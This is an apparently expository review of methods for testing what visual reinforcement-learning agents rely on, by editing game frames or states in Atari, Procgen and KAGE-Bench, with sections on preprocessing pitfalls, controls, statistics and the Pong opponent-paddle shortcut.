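Painting can produce a picture that is possible in the game. Atrey and colleagues point out that an experimenter could make their edits to Breakout's wall by changing only pixels, though with more effort. Editing the state can also produce an unusual scene. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 angles. When launched horizontally, it bounced between the side walls forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle, so no agent could have scored.

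### What preprocessing does to an edit

The network receives the edit only after preprocessing. Delfosse and colleagues list the steps in a widely used PPO set-up for Atari, which JAXtari copies:

1. Repeat each action for four frames.
2. Combine the last two of those frames by keeping the larger value at each pixel.
3. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels.
4. Stack the latest four pictures, and divide the pixel values by 255.

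This pipeline shrinks the whole screen without cropping it, unlike the 2013 pipeline of Mnih and colleagues. An agent trained this way can use the score display at the top, so an edit there may change the agent's behavior.

**Greyscale.** A common formula for converting a colour to grey is

brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue,

where each colour value runs from 0 to 255. It gives these results:

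| Colour | Red, green, blue | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Pure red | 255, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Pure green | 0, 255, 0 | 150 |
| Pure blue | 0, 0, 255 | 29 |
| Yellow | 255, 255, 0 | 226 |
| Dark green | 0, 130, 0 | 76 |

Repainting a red car dark green changes nothing for this agent, so the experimenter can't learn anything about colour from its response. Repainting the car blue lowers its brightness by 47, and repainting it yellow raises it by 150. A stronger response to yellow than to blue may therefore just reflect the larger change in brightness.

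The effect of a recolouring also depends on the background. After conversion to greyscale, a pure green car disappears against a grey road of brightness 150, so the edit effectively removes the car. A yellow car is lighter than the same road, whereas the red one was darker, so the contrast reverses along the car's whole outline. Some software uses other weights for the conversion, so the experimenter should run the agent's own conversion code on the colours before choosing them. Procgen agents receive colour images, so they don't have this problem.

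When a network's input is a stack of four pictures taken four frames apart, the oldest shows the game twelve frames before the newest. If an experimenter deletes a car from only the newest picture, the car remains in the other three, so the stack shows a car that has just vanished. Recolouring the car in only the newest picture makes it seem to flash, and moving it to another lane in that picture makes it seem to jump sideways faster than anything in the game can move.

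An experimenter who edits the pictures directly has to change all four in the stack, and must find the car in each one because it was moving. To put the car in another lane, they should shift it by the same amount in every picture to keep its apparent speed the same. An experimenter who edits the game state can save the state four decisions before the moment of interest, edit a copy, and play the same four actions in both versions. Every picture in the edited stack then comes from the edited game.

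Step 2 of the pipeline can also interfere with an edit, though this is a smaller problem. The Atari sometimes draws only some of its sprites in a given frame, as Tosch and colleagues noticed when an enemy in Amidar seemed to be missing. Step 2 keeps the larger value of each pixel from two frames, which restores a bright sprite that one of them lacks. But it also restores a bright ball that an experimenter erased from only one frame. If the experimenter moves the ball after the first frame and before the second, the ball appears in both places.

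If an agent has internal memory, what it received before the edit can still affect its choice, so editing every frame is not enough. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well with repeated edits on such agents.

The standard pipeline shrinks the Atari screen from 160 by 210 pixels to 84 by 84, so an object two pixels wide and four pixels tall ends up covering about one pixel by one and a half. One HackAtari edit shifts the shields in Space Invaders one pixel to the right. After shrinking, that shift is about half a pixel, and it changes the network's input mainly by slightly altering the shades of grey along the shields' edges.

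Procgen's Maze shows how badly shrinking the image can undermine a test. The game draws its picture at 512 by 512 pixels for people and reduces it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, which have 25 squares on each side, each square ends up two or three pixels across. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined 100 randomly chosen levels and found that a line-shaped goal disappeared in about half of them and a gem in about a fifth. The objects that remained covered one to four pixels.

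In an earlier experiment in this game, agents choosing between a yellow gem and a red line generally went to the gem. In about half of those choices, the line may not have been in the agent's picture, so the result is weaker evidence of a preference for colour than it seemed. Poor visibility may also have affected what the agents learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that an agent that often can't see its goal might learn a rule such as following the left-hand wall. Their own experiments used five-by-five mazes, where both shapes stayed visible.

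JAXtari shrinks each sprite beforehand and draws the scene at the small size, rather than shrinking the finished picture. This is faster, but the pixels along the edges could come out differently. Researchers should therefore test an agent with the same drawing method used in its training.

### A checklist for verifying an edit

Most of these problems come to light if the experimenter checks the edit before running the agent on it.

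1. **View the edit at the agent's resolution.** Save the numbers that go into the network, enlarge all four stacked pictures, and subtract the unedited version from the edited one. The difference should be zero everywhere except where the edit was meant to be, and it should not be zero there. Some agents receive a list of objects instead of a picture, and for them the list is the thing to check. HackAtari's "hidden_enemy" option in Pong removes the opponent only from that list, so an agent that plays from images would notice no change.

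2. **Compare the game states before and after.** For an Atari game, this means comparing the 128 memory values, which the Farama Foundation's documentation for Pong lists as one of the available forms of observation. Only the intended values should differ. Then play the same actions in both versions for a few steps and compare again, since the game may have overwritten the edit, as it does with cell 50 in Pong. JAXAtari's documentation describes a viewer that shows which memory cells changed after each step. Random events need the same seed in both versions. Blüml and colleagues, for example, tested agents in an emulator that repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, which is enough to make two identical games diverge.

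3. **Confirm that the rules and rewards are unchanged.** After a pure change of appearance, the same actions with the same random numbers should produce the same points, the same lost lives and the same ending. An option's name is a poor guide to what it does. JAXtari's "chickens" option for Kangaroo redraws the monkeys as chickens but also stops them throwing coconuts, while "_chickens", with an underscore, changes only the picture. In HackAtari's version of Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks, the option that replaces two banks with police cars also changes the points for a robbery. If the edit is meant to change how the game works, the experimenter should at least confirm that a player can still score. Delfosse and colleagues did this for several HackAtari games by training new agents on the edited versions.

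## Measuring the response and setting controls

Once an edit passes these checks, the experimenter quantifies how differently the agent responds to the two versions of the scene. The comparison can cover a single decision, the network's predicted return, the object the agent goes to, or a whole episode. An edit that barely changes one of these can change another a great deal.

### Action probabilities on paired frames

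The most direct method is to give the policy a saved frame and an edited copy of it, and compare the two sets of action probabilities. The game does not run on, so the two versions have no time to drift apart. A common summary is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D(p, q) = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁ and q₁ are the probabilities of the first action before and after the edit, and so on for the other actions. The distance is 0 if the probabilities don't change, and 1 if the policy moves all its probability to actions it would never have taken before the edit. It also equals the largest change in the probability of any action or group of actions. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it to compare behaviour in two versions of a task that differ only in their graphics.

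Suppose the figure in the road game waits with probability 0.70, steps forward with probability 0.20 and steps back with probability 0.10. When the car turns blue, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The absolute differences are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to 0.60. The distance is half that sum, or 0.30.

A distance of 0.30 is hard to judge on its own, because a network's output usually shifts a little whenever its input changes. The experimenter therefore needs a null edit, a change of similar size that should not matter, such as the same colour shift applied to a hut beside the road. If the probabilities then become 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13, the distance is 0.05, so changing the car's colour moved the policy six times as far as changing the hut's. If the hut edit had given a distance of 0.28, there would be no good evidence that the car's colour was special.

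Values near the top of the scale are easier to recognise. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same distance measure to models that judge statements about photographs. In one example, a model judged the statement that a woman was wearing sunglasses. Erasing the sunglasses from the photograph changed its answer by 0.996.

Total variation distance doesn't show which actions gained probability, so the experimenter should report that too. If the blue car had changed the probabilities to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the distance would again be 0.30, but the agent would have become less decided instead of more inclined to step out. Merging actions that do the same thing also helps. Two of Pong's six actions move the paddle up, and a policy that switched from one to the other would produce a large distance without playing any differently.

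DQN agents don't output action probabilities, so the experimenter can instead count how often an edit changes the preferred action. For a driving agent, the experimenter can directly compare steering and braking with and without the edit.

A distance on single frames is also a poor guide to consequences. A shift of 0.30 may be harmless on an empty road and fatal at the kerb. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves that when something alters an agent's observations, its expected return can fall by at most

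2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest reward possible in one step, and D is the largest distance in any state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R × D is about 19,800. But no two policies can differ by more than 200 × R in discounted return, so the limit is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.01. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar link with KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Neither result lets an experimenter convert a distance of 0.30 into lost points.

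### Value estimates and choices between objects

If the network produces a value estimate, the experimenter can compare the estimates for the paired frames. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a PPO agent trained on CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the end. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

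However, the value estimate and the policy can rely on different cues. Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, so an agent seeking high value should have stayed there. Instead, the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The value estimate had apparently come to depend on the wall, while the policy moved the agent right regardless.

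An agent's value estimate can also stay high when it starts playing badly. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a DQN agent on a rewritten version of Amidar, then changed the starting scene slightly, for example by moving the player or filling in some of the track. They compared the agent's value estimate with the return it then collected. In ordinary play the estimate was sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low, but in the edited games it was consistently too high. After some edits the agent mostly stood still.

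A cue-conflict test instead records which of two objects the agent goes to. This addresses claims about colour and shape more directly, but distance and layout can distort the result. An agent that goes to whichever object is nearer will appear to prefer gems if the gems are nearer, so each layout should appear twice, with the objects swapped. The experimenter also needs to know how often the agent would reach an object by accident, which Langosco and colleagues estimated for CoinRun by treating the coin as invisible.

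### The induced state policy

Return and success over whole episodes reflect the consequences of every decision, but many things can lower them. *KAGE-Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the conditions under which a drop must come from how the policy processes the image.

Let *s* be the game state, *o* the image, *a* the action and ξ the settings that control how the game draws its pictures. The game draws image *o* from state *s* with probability O_ξ(*o* | *s*), and the policy then chooses action *a* with probability π(*a* | *o*). Averaging over all the images that the game might draw gives what *KAGE-Bench* calls the induced state policy:

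π_ξ(*a* | *s*) = Σₒ π(*a* | *o*) × O_ξ(*o* | *s*)

An agent's induced state policy is the probability of each action in each game state, even though the agent never receives the state. For example, a game might flicker so that each frame is equally likely to be bright or dark. At the edge of a gap, the agent jumps with probability 0.9 if the frame is bright and 0.3 if it is dark, so the induced probability of jumping there is the average, 0.6. If the flicker stops and every frame is bright, that probability rises to 0.9, although neither the gap nor the network has changed.

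The proof has three steps:

1. In any given state, the agent's action has exactly the probabilities of the induced state policy.
2. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the drawing settings do not affect those rules.
3. Every sequence of states and actions is therefore as likely as it would be if an agent with direct access to the state had followed the induced policy.

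Return, distance travelled and success depend only on that sequence. If any of them gets worse when only the drawing changes, the induced policy must have changed. The network's weights are the same, so the change must come from how the network responds to the new images.

The theorem applies only to policies that have no memory and choose each action from the current image. It also doesn't explain why the policy responded badly. The policy may have relied on the altered feature, or the edited image may have been so unfamiliar that the network's output was close to arbitrary.

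### What KAGE-Bench found

The game is a side-scrolling platformer in which the agent runs right and jumps over uneven ground. An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the agent travels 490 units, close to the maximum possible. The agent is a PPO policy with three convolutional layers and receives one colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels at a time.

The benchmark has 34 pairs of settings, one for training and one for testing. Most change a single visual feature. For each pair, ten training seeds ran for 25 million steps, with regular tests of 128 episodes on both settings. The pairs fall into six groups:

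| What changed | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, changed setting | Fall in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2.4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30.5% |
| Added figures or shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4.0% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 20.8% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 11.7% |
| Colour of the ground | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4.0% |

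Image filters, such as shifts in hue or brightness, cut success from 0.83 to 0.11 but reduced distance by only 11.7 per cent. Someone who measured only distance would conclude that the agents had coped fairly well. Measuring only success can exaggerate the harm, because success depends on a threshold near the end of the course. Recolouring the ground shortened the average run by 18 units, from 452 to 434, but cut success by more than half.

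The return has a different weakness, which is that it reflects how economically the agent moved much more than whether it finished. Under the default settings, each new unit of distance adds 0.2 points and each jump subtracts 10, so stopping 50 units short lowers the return by no more than one extra jump would.

Three of the pairs come close to a factorial design, in which an experimenter changes two features separately and then together. In all three, the player was a teal circle during training.

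| Test player | Success in training | Success in test | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teal line (new shape) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 30.0% |
| Pink circle (new colour) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 14.1% |
| Pink line (both) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 31.3% |

If the changes of shape and colour acted independently, making both should have cut success by about 40 per cent, since 0.700 × 0.859 is roughly 0.60. Success actually fell by 31.3 per cent, barely more than the 30 per cent for shape alone. This might suggest that shape matters about twice as much as colour, and that colour adds almost nothing once the shape has changed.

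The data are too weak for that. Each row comes from a separate set of ten training runs, although the training player was the same. Success in training ranged from 0.70 to 0.99 on what should have been the same task, so differences between seeds had a larger effect than either edit. The 0.70 has a standard error of 0.15, which is what ten runs would give if seven learned the game and three failed completely. A proper factorial test would test each agent in one trained set with all four players.

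For each run, *KAGE-Bench* records the best value of each measure at any point in training, to estimate how much transfer is achievable. The best success before and after a change can therefore come from different stages of training, as can the best distance. Under one filter that jitters the colours, distance rose from 407 to 421 while success fell from 0.80 to 0.07, but these values may not all come from the same version of the agent.

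A policy that ignores the image and always presses right and jump succeeds 59 per cent of the time. The agents' average success rate of 60 per cent after changes to the player's appearance is therefore no evidence that they were still using the image. The return does distinguish the two, at about −5,000 for the fixed policy and an average of about −409 for the agents after those changes.

These results come from one game and one kind of agent, and a pilot run with the same kind of agent guided the choice of pairs. A PPO variant trained on images with random coloured patches did better on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but worse when the ground changed colour, with a success rate of 0.04 instead of 0.32. Training on more varied backgrounds also helped. Agents trained on a black background mostly failed when photographs replaced it, but those trained on three photographs did just as well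 with a fourth. The order of the groups in the first table therefore gives little reason to expect the same order in other games or with other agents.

### Null edits and positive controls

A good null edit should match the real edit in everything except the cue, using the same editing method and changing a similar number of pixels by a similar amount after preprocessing, in the same frames. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, includes a sham edit that runs the same editing software over the same area but leaves the cue in place. In the road game, this would mean erasing the car with the painting tool and painting an identical car back. Any response to this edit must come from traces of the tool. A second control replaces the network's internal signals for a region just outside the cue, and skips images with no room for a suitable region.

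The two kinds of null edit check for different problems. A sham edit checks for damage done by the editing method, while recolouring the hut checks whether the agent responds to colour changes anywhere. *VLA-Trace* (2026) takes a similar approach with robot policies such as OpenVLA, which learned from demonstrations. It masks either the object the robot should handle or the background, fills the gap in several styles, and interprets each drop in success based on which region was masked and how it was filled.

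Timing matters because a policy can be more sensitive to disturbance at some moments than at others. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports that weakening an agent's memory signal by 1 per cent in Pong and Breakout changed the policy most just before the ball met the paddle. The policy might have been sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. If an experimenter edits the ball in those frames but makes the null edits when the ball is far from the paddle, the ball will seem more important than it is.

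The *KAGE-Bench* results show how much the choice of null edit can matter. Adding background characters from 27 sets of artwork left success at 0.80, but adding seven moving shapes that looked like the player cut it from 0.75 to 0.06. Extra moving figures were evidently not enough to disrupt an agent, though the comparison is imperfect because the player was a skeleton in the first test and a teal circle in the second.

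A positive control is an edit that any working agent must respond to. In the road game, the experimenter could replace the scene with an empty road and an unlit lamp, a scene in which the agent normally steps out. If the measure barely changes, it is also too insensitive to detect a response to the car's colour. A common cause is a policy that gives one action a probability close to 1. An agent that waits with probability 0.999 can't become noticeably more likely to wait, so the test frames should include some in which the agent's action probabilities are more even.

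For whole episodes, the equivalent is a floor and a ceiling on performance. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) studied a simulated air-hockey defender and first ran two simple controllers on 216 shots. The controller that never moved conceded 208 goals, and the one with full information about the puck saved 214 shots. Defending therefore required a response, and almost every shot could be saved.

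Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each edited version of Amidar to estimate how well an agent could do there. In four of the five versions, these agents scored between 74 and 94 per cent of what the original agent scored in the ordinary game, so the difficulty of those versions does not explain the original agent's failures in them. In the version with fewer enemies, the new agent scored only 14 per cent. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so that agent had probably trained badly, and its score does not show how well an agent could do.

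### Training seeds and intervals

Testing one agent on a thousand frames can give a precise result about that agent, but a claim about PPO agents in general requires testing agents trained from several seeds, with the number of seeds as the sample size.

Paired differences make good use of a small number of seeds. In this constructed example, five agents play the same levels before and after an edit:

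| Agent | Success before | Success after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.10 |

The edit had a consistent effect, lowering every agent's score by between 0.08 and 0.11. The average drop of 0.10 could still look like chance because the "before" and "after" columns overlap so much. *KAGE-Bench* reports a standard error for each setting but not for the drop, so some of its gaps may be more certain than they look.

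*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends using the bootstrap to calculate an interval for the average paired difference. The experimenter draws 10,000 samples from the observed differences, each as large as the original set and allowing repeats, and averages each sample. The middle 95 per cent of these averages forms the interval. If it is wide and includes zero, the experiment may have been too small, and the experimenter can't conclude that the edit had no effect.

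Neighbouring frames in an episode are nearly identical, so the experimenter should resample whole episodes. When there are several trained agents, Fan and Obst resample both the training seeds and the shots. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests setting the agent's seed and the environment's seed separately, which lets the experimenter give every agent the same levels.

A correctly calculated interval can still be too narrow if there are few seeds. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrapped 95 per cent intervals often missed the true value in small samples, and that reliable intervals needed at least 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. That analysis compared whole algorithms, whereas paired differences vary less and may need fewer seeds. Even so, an interval from five or ten seeds is only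 a rough guide.

### Agents with memory

An experimenter can test an agent with internal memory in two ways. One is to play an unedited episode, copy the agent's memory, and show the agent a single edited frame. This measures the effect of the new frame alone, but the frame conflicts with the agent's memory, for example by showing a blue car that was red in earlier frames. The other is to edit every frame from the start, which avoids the mismatch but combines the effect of the current frame with that of the agent's altered history.

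An edit can also affect an agent's decisions after the edit ends. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) added noise to one frame of a recorded game and followed the agent's later decisions, including in games where the current frame contained everything needed to play. The noise remained in the agents' memory and changed their preferred actions long afterwards. Shuffling the first few ordinary frames had a similar effect. To test several edits to one episode, an experimenter should therefore reset the agent and replay the episode for each one. The null edits should last as long as the real ones.

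An edit can also target an agent's memory. Fan and Obst trained their air-hockey defender by reinforcement learning on coordinates instead of images, and hid the puck from it for 400 milliseconds. The defender saved 96.0 per cent of 225 shots. When they erased its memory at the moment the puck disappeared, it saved 50.2 per cent of the same shots, a paired drop of 45.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 38.7 to 52.9). They also ran the same code on shots in which the puck stayed visible, so the erasure never took place. All 225 records were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, which rules out a side effect of the test software.

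### Incompetence or a different cue

Even with good controls, a large drop in return could mean either that the agent is competently following another cue or that it can no longer play. Langosco and colleagues call the first case goal misgeneralization and the second a failure of capability. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a relocated coin to the end of the level is still playing well, but it collects as little reward as one that falls into a pit. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent showed a failure of capability, since it often ended an episode without covering any new track.

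Langosco and colleagues also tried to quantify the distinction. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

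*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a condition that is easier to apply. The agent must still have the abilities that the intended task requires, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. An experimenter can look for both by counting separately how often the agent reached the intended object, reached the competing one, died, or ran out of time. The abilities need checking in the edited game. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents in ordinary CoinRun levels, which shows that the agents had learned to play but not that they could still play when the coin was moved.

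By this standard, the filter results in *KAGE-Bench* remain ambiguous. The agents still covered most of the distance, so they could still run and jump, but the game has no competing object they could have followed instead.

In the road game, two more tests would help explain why the agent steps out in front of a blue car. The first removes the car and switches off the lamp, but colors a harmless part of the scenery the same blue. A competent agent should cross as quickly as usual. The second keeps the blue car and adds a red disc in the far lane. If the agent crosses normally in the first test and waits in the second, it is probably following red. If it wanders back and forth in both, the unfamiliar blue has disrupted its play, and its mistake in front of the blue car is weak evidence of which cue it normally uses.

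## Atari tests that hide, freeze or recolour objects

In Pong, researchers have come closer than in any other Atari game to distinguishing the effect of losing a cue from a general loss of skill. Trained agents easily beat the built-in opponent in the ordinary game. They lose badly when researchers hide the opponent's paddle, or freeze it while the ball is moving towards the agent, although neither edit changes the ball or the agent's own paddle.

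### How the Pong shortcut came to light

The shortcut first showed up in an agent whose rules a person could read. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. A fixed set of functions turns the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
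3. A small network learns by PPO to choose actions from these numbers, and another algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions.

In Pong, the tree selected moves using the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This led the researchers to examine the opponent, and they found that it follows the ball's height with a small delay. They ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The rank-based Spearman and Kendall correlations were 0.995 and 0.964.

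A rough calculation shows how well the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height. If that height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels through which the agent's paddle can move, a correlation of 0.996 gives a typical error of about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so copying the opponent would usually put it in the right place. The opponent's paddle is also much bigger than the ball in the shrunken picture that an image-based agent receives, and Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers, which makes the paddle the steadier cue.

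They then tested whether ordinary image-based agents had learned the same thing. These were PPO agents with a convolutional network and a stack of four grey frames, trained for 20 million frames on each of three seeds. The score is points won minus points lost, and the first side to 21 wins. In the original game the agents averaged 16.4, slightly above the standard human score of 14.6, while random play scores −20.7. When the opponent was invisible but still playing, the PPO agents fell to about the level of random play, as did DQN agents.

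The saliency maps of both the PPO and DQN agents did not show this, since they highlighted the ball as well as the two paddles.

### What the Pong edits establish

When the opponent is hidden, an agent could fail simply because the scene is unfamiliar, since no training frame had only one paddle in it. LazyEnemy, which freezes the opponent, avoids most of this problem because both paddles stay on the screen. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO agents trained for 10 million frames scored 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. New agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so the edited game is no harder to win.

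The edit therefore shows that these agents need the opponent's paddle to move normally to play well, even with the ball in every frame. It doesn't show that they ignore the ball completely. A score of −12.6 means losing about 21 to 8, whereas a random player wins about one point per game. Either the agents make some use of the ball, or it sometimes happens to arrive near the height at which the opponent froze.

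Two further concept-bottleneck experiments support the same interpretation. In the first, agents trained without the opponent in their list of objects could play when the opponent was invisible, and scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the full list. An agent can therefore win at Pong without knowing where the opponent is. In the second, agents trained with an added reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball did not depend on the opponent.

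In the first of these experiments, ordinary training doesn't correct the shortcut because following the opponent earns almost the same score as following the ball. The object-based agents followed the opponent even though they received the ball's position as a number, so trouble finding the ball in a picture can't be the reason.

Imitation learning can produce similar shortcuts on Atari. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) displayed the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done, and agents trained on human demonstrations learned to repeat it. Training the network to respond most strongly where the human players had looked reduced the problem. The researchers added this misleading cue themselves, while the one in Pong is part of the original game and agents learned to use it from reward.

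### Scores before and after nine edits

The first HackAtari paper tested PPO agents on nine edits to eight games. All scores are averages over three training seeds. The paper also gives scores for new agents trained on the edited game, for at least three human players per game, and for random play.

| Game and edit | PPO, original | PPO, edited | PPO trained on the edit | People, original | People, edited | Random, edited |
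|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Freeway: cars travel side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Frostbite: ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59 |
| Pong: LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |
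| Boxing: one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |

Painting all the cars in Freeway black reduced the agents' crossings by about a fifth, to 24.6. The agents therefore don't recognise cars only by their usual shades of grey, but this test covers just one other colour. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests colour more thoroughly in Breakout. It pairs each of five paddle colours with each of five brick colours and runs 30 episodes of every combination, so the effect of the paddle's colour can be separated from that of the bricks'.

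**Movement.** The same Freeway agents made about a third fewer crossings when the cars travelled side by side, a larger drop than the change of colour caused. This suggests that they rely more on the usual pattern of gaps in the traffic than on the cars' colours, though the evidence is thin, with three seeds and one edit of each kind. In Frostbite, the agents scored slightly less on still ice than on moving ice, although still ice should be easier to jump across. Agents trained on still ice scored about three times as much on it.

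Changing the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man cut the score by 80 per cent. The walls, pellets and ghosts looked the same as before, so the agents had probably learned routes through one maze rather than how to navigate mazes in general. The edit can't show what triggers each turn on those routes.

Removing the shields in Space Invaders lowered the agents' score by about a third, although agents trained without shields did better than the original agents. The original agents may have used the shields as landmarks or as cover. In Boxing, the agents lost nearly all their lead when they could punch with only one arm. This edit removes one of the agent's abilities, and people did worse too, so it tests adaptability more than reliance on anything in the picture.

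The zeros in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong have a different explanation. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and do that, so they score zero when the monkeys are removed. New agents trained without the monkeys also scored zero, presumably because they almost never reached a reward by chance. The result shows that the original agents hadn't learned to climb to the joey, but it doesn't show how they recognise a monkey.

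The human scores are also hard to interpret. Repainting the cars in Freeway doesn't make the road any easier to cross, yet people's average rose from 21.7 to 29.3. With so few players this could be chance, or they may have improved with practice, in which case some of the gains in the other rows also come from practice. In Pong, these players lost heavily in both versions, so their steady score against the lazy opponent is weak evidence of how well a competent human would cope.

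### The larger study with human players

Blüml and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2025, with several learning algorithms and network designs. They focused on edits that make a game simpler or leave its difficulty about the same. The paper lists 32 variations of 17 games, though it gives the number of variations as 30 at one point. The human comparison covers 15 games. 160 people completed it, and the analysis kept 128 of them, although one passage gives 134. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusions.

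The agents generally did much worse on the edited games. IMPALA agents lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison, while people did worse on only two. This comparison had many more players than the 2024 table, so the contrast in that table is unlikely to be due to a few unusual players.

One of the clearest failures came when Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars in Freeway and agents failed to cross the road. This edit is the Atari counterpart of parking the red car in the road game. An agent that tracked danger should have walked across, so the result counts against the claim that these agents respond to cars as things that might hit them.

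It is much harder to say what the agents respond to instead. An agent that stops whenever a car-shaped object is near its path would get stuck, and so would one that times its steps by the usual flow of traffic. It is also possible that training never included four identical pictures of a busy road, so the network's output for them was close to arbitrary. Separating these explanations would require smaller edits, such as stopping the cars in one lane at a time and recording where the chicken waits.

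HackAtari can move the shields in Space Invaders by one, two or three pixels. This changes the game far less than removing them, since they still block shots. Having three sizes of shift is useful because an agent that shoots from memorised spots beside the shields should do steadily worse as the shift grows. If the smallest shift did as much harm as the largest, the cause would more likely be the altered shades along the shields' edges than their position.

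*JAXtari* (2026) has since greatly reduced the computing time such tests need. Delfosse and colleagues tested their PPO agents on edited versions of the games they had trained on, with ten runs per seed, and plotted the change for each edit separately. The suite can also replace every sprite with a single-colour rectangle while keeping the rules the same. This is a demanding test of object identity because every object keeps its role but loses its usual look.

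### Agents that receive objects instead of pictures

An object-centred agent receives a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents of this kind, and recolouring hardly affected them. Much of this robustness follows from how the agents are built, so it is limited evidence that they track what objects do. If the description gives each object's type and position but not its colour, a red car and a blue car produce exactly the same input, and the network has to choose the same action whatever it has learned.

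Whether a concept-bottleneck agent can rely on colour depends on what its object description includes. The full object list includes red, green and blue values, so an agent trained on it could learn to use them. The researchers removed these values for all nine games in the versions they guided by hand, so those agents can't respond to recolouring.

Agents built this way rely on the object extractor to recognise objects. For their Atari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues read the objects directly from the console's memory, so recolouring an object could not hide it. They also trained some agents with an imperfect extractor, which missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. These agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But such errors are random, whereas an extractor that works from images and fails to recognise a blue car would miss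 it in every frame.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) compares several halfway options. Its method, OCCAM, finds the objects in each frame and blanks out everything else before the frame reaches the network. It can keep the objects' pixels, replace every object with an identical plain block, give each type of object its own shade, or put each type in a separate picture. The scores below are from Amidar, where one edit draws the enemies as pigs and another draws the player as a paint roller.

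| What the agent receives | Original game | Enemies drawn as pigs | Player drawn as a roller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 565 | 555 | 150 |
| Objects' own pixels | 491 | 352 | 323 |
| Identical blocks | 520 | 531 | 541 |
| One shade per type | 449 | 526 | 439 |
| One picture per type | 526 | 108 | 527 |
| List of object properties | 199 | 322 | 202 |

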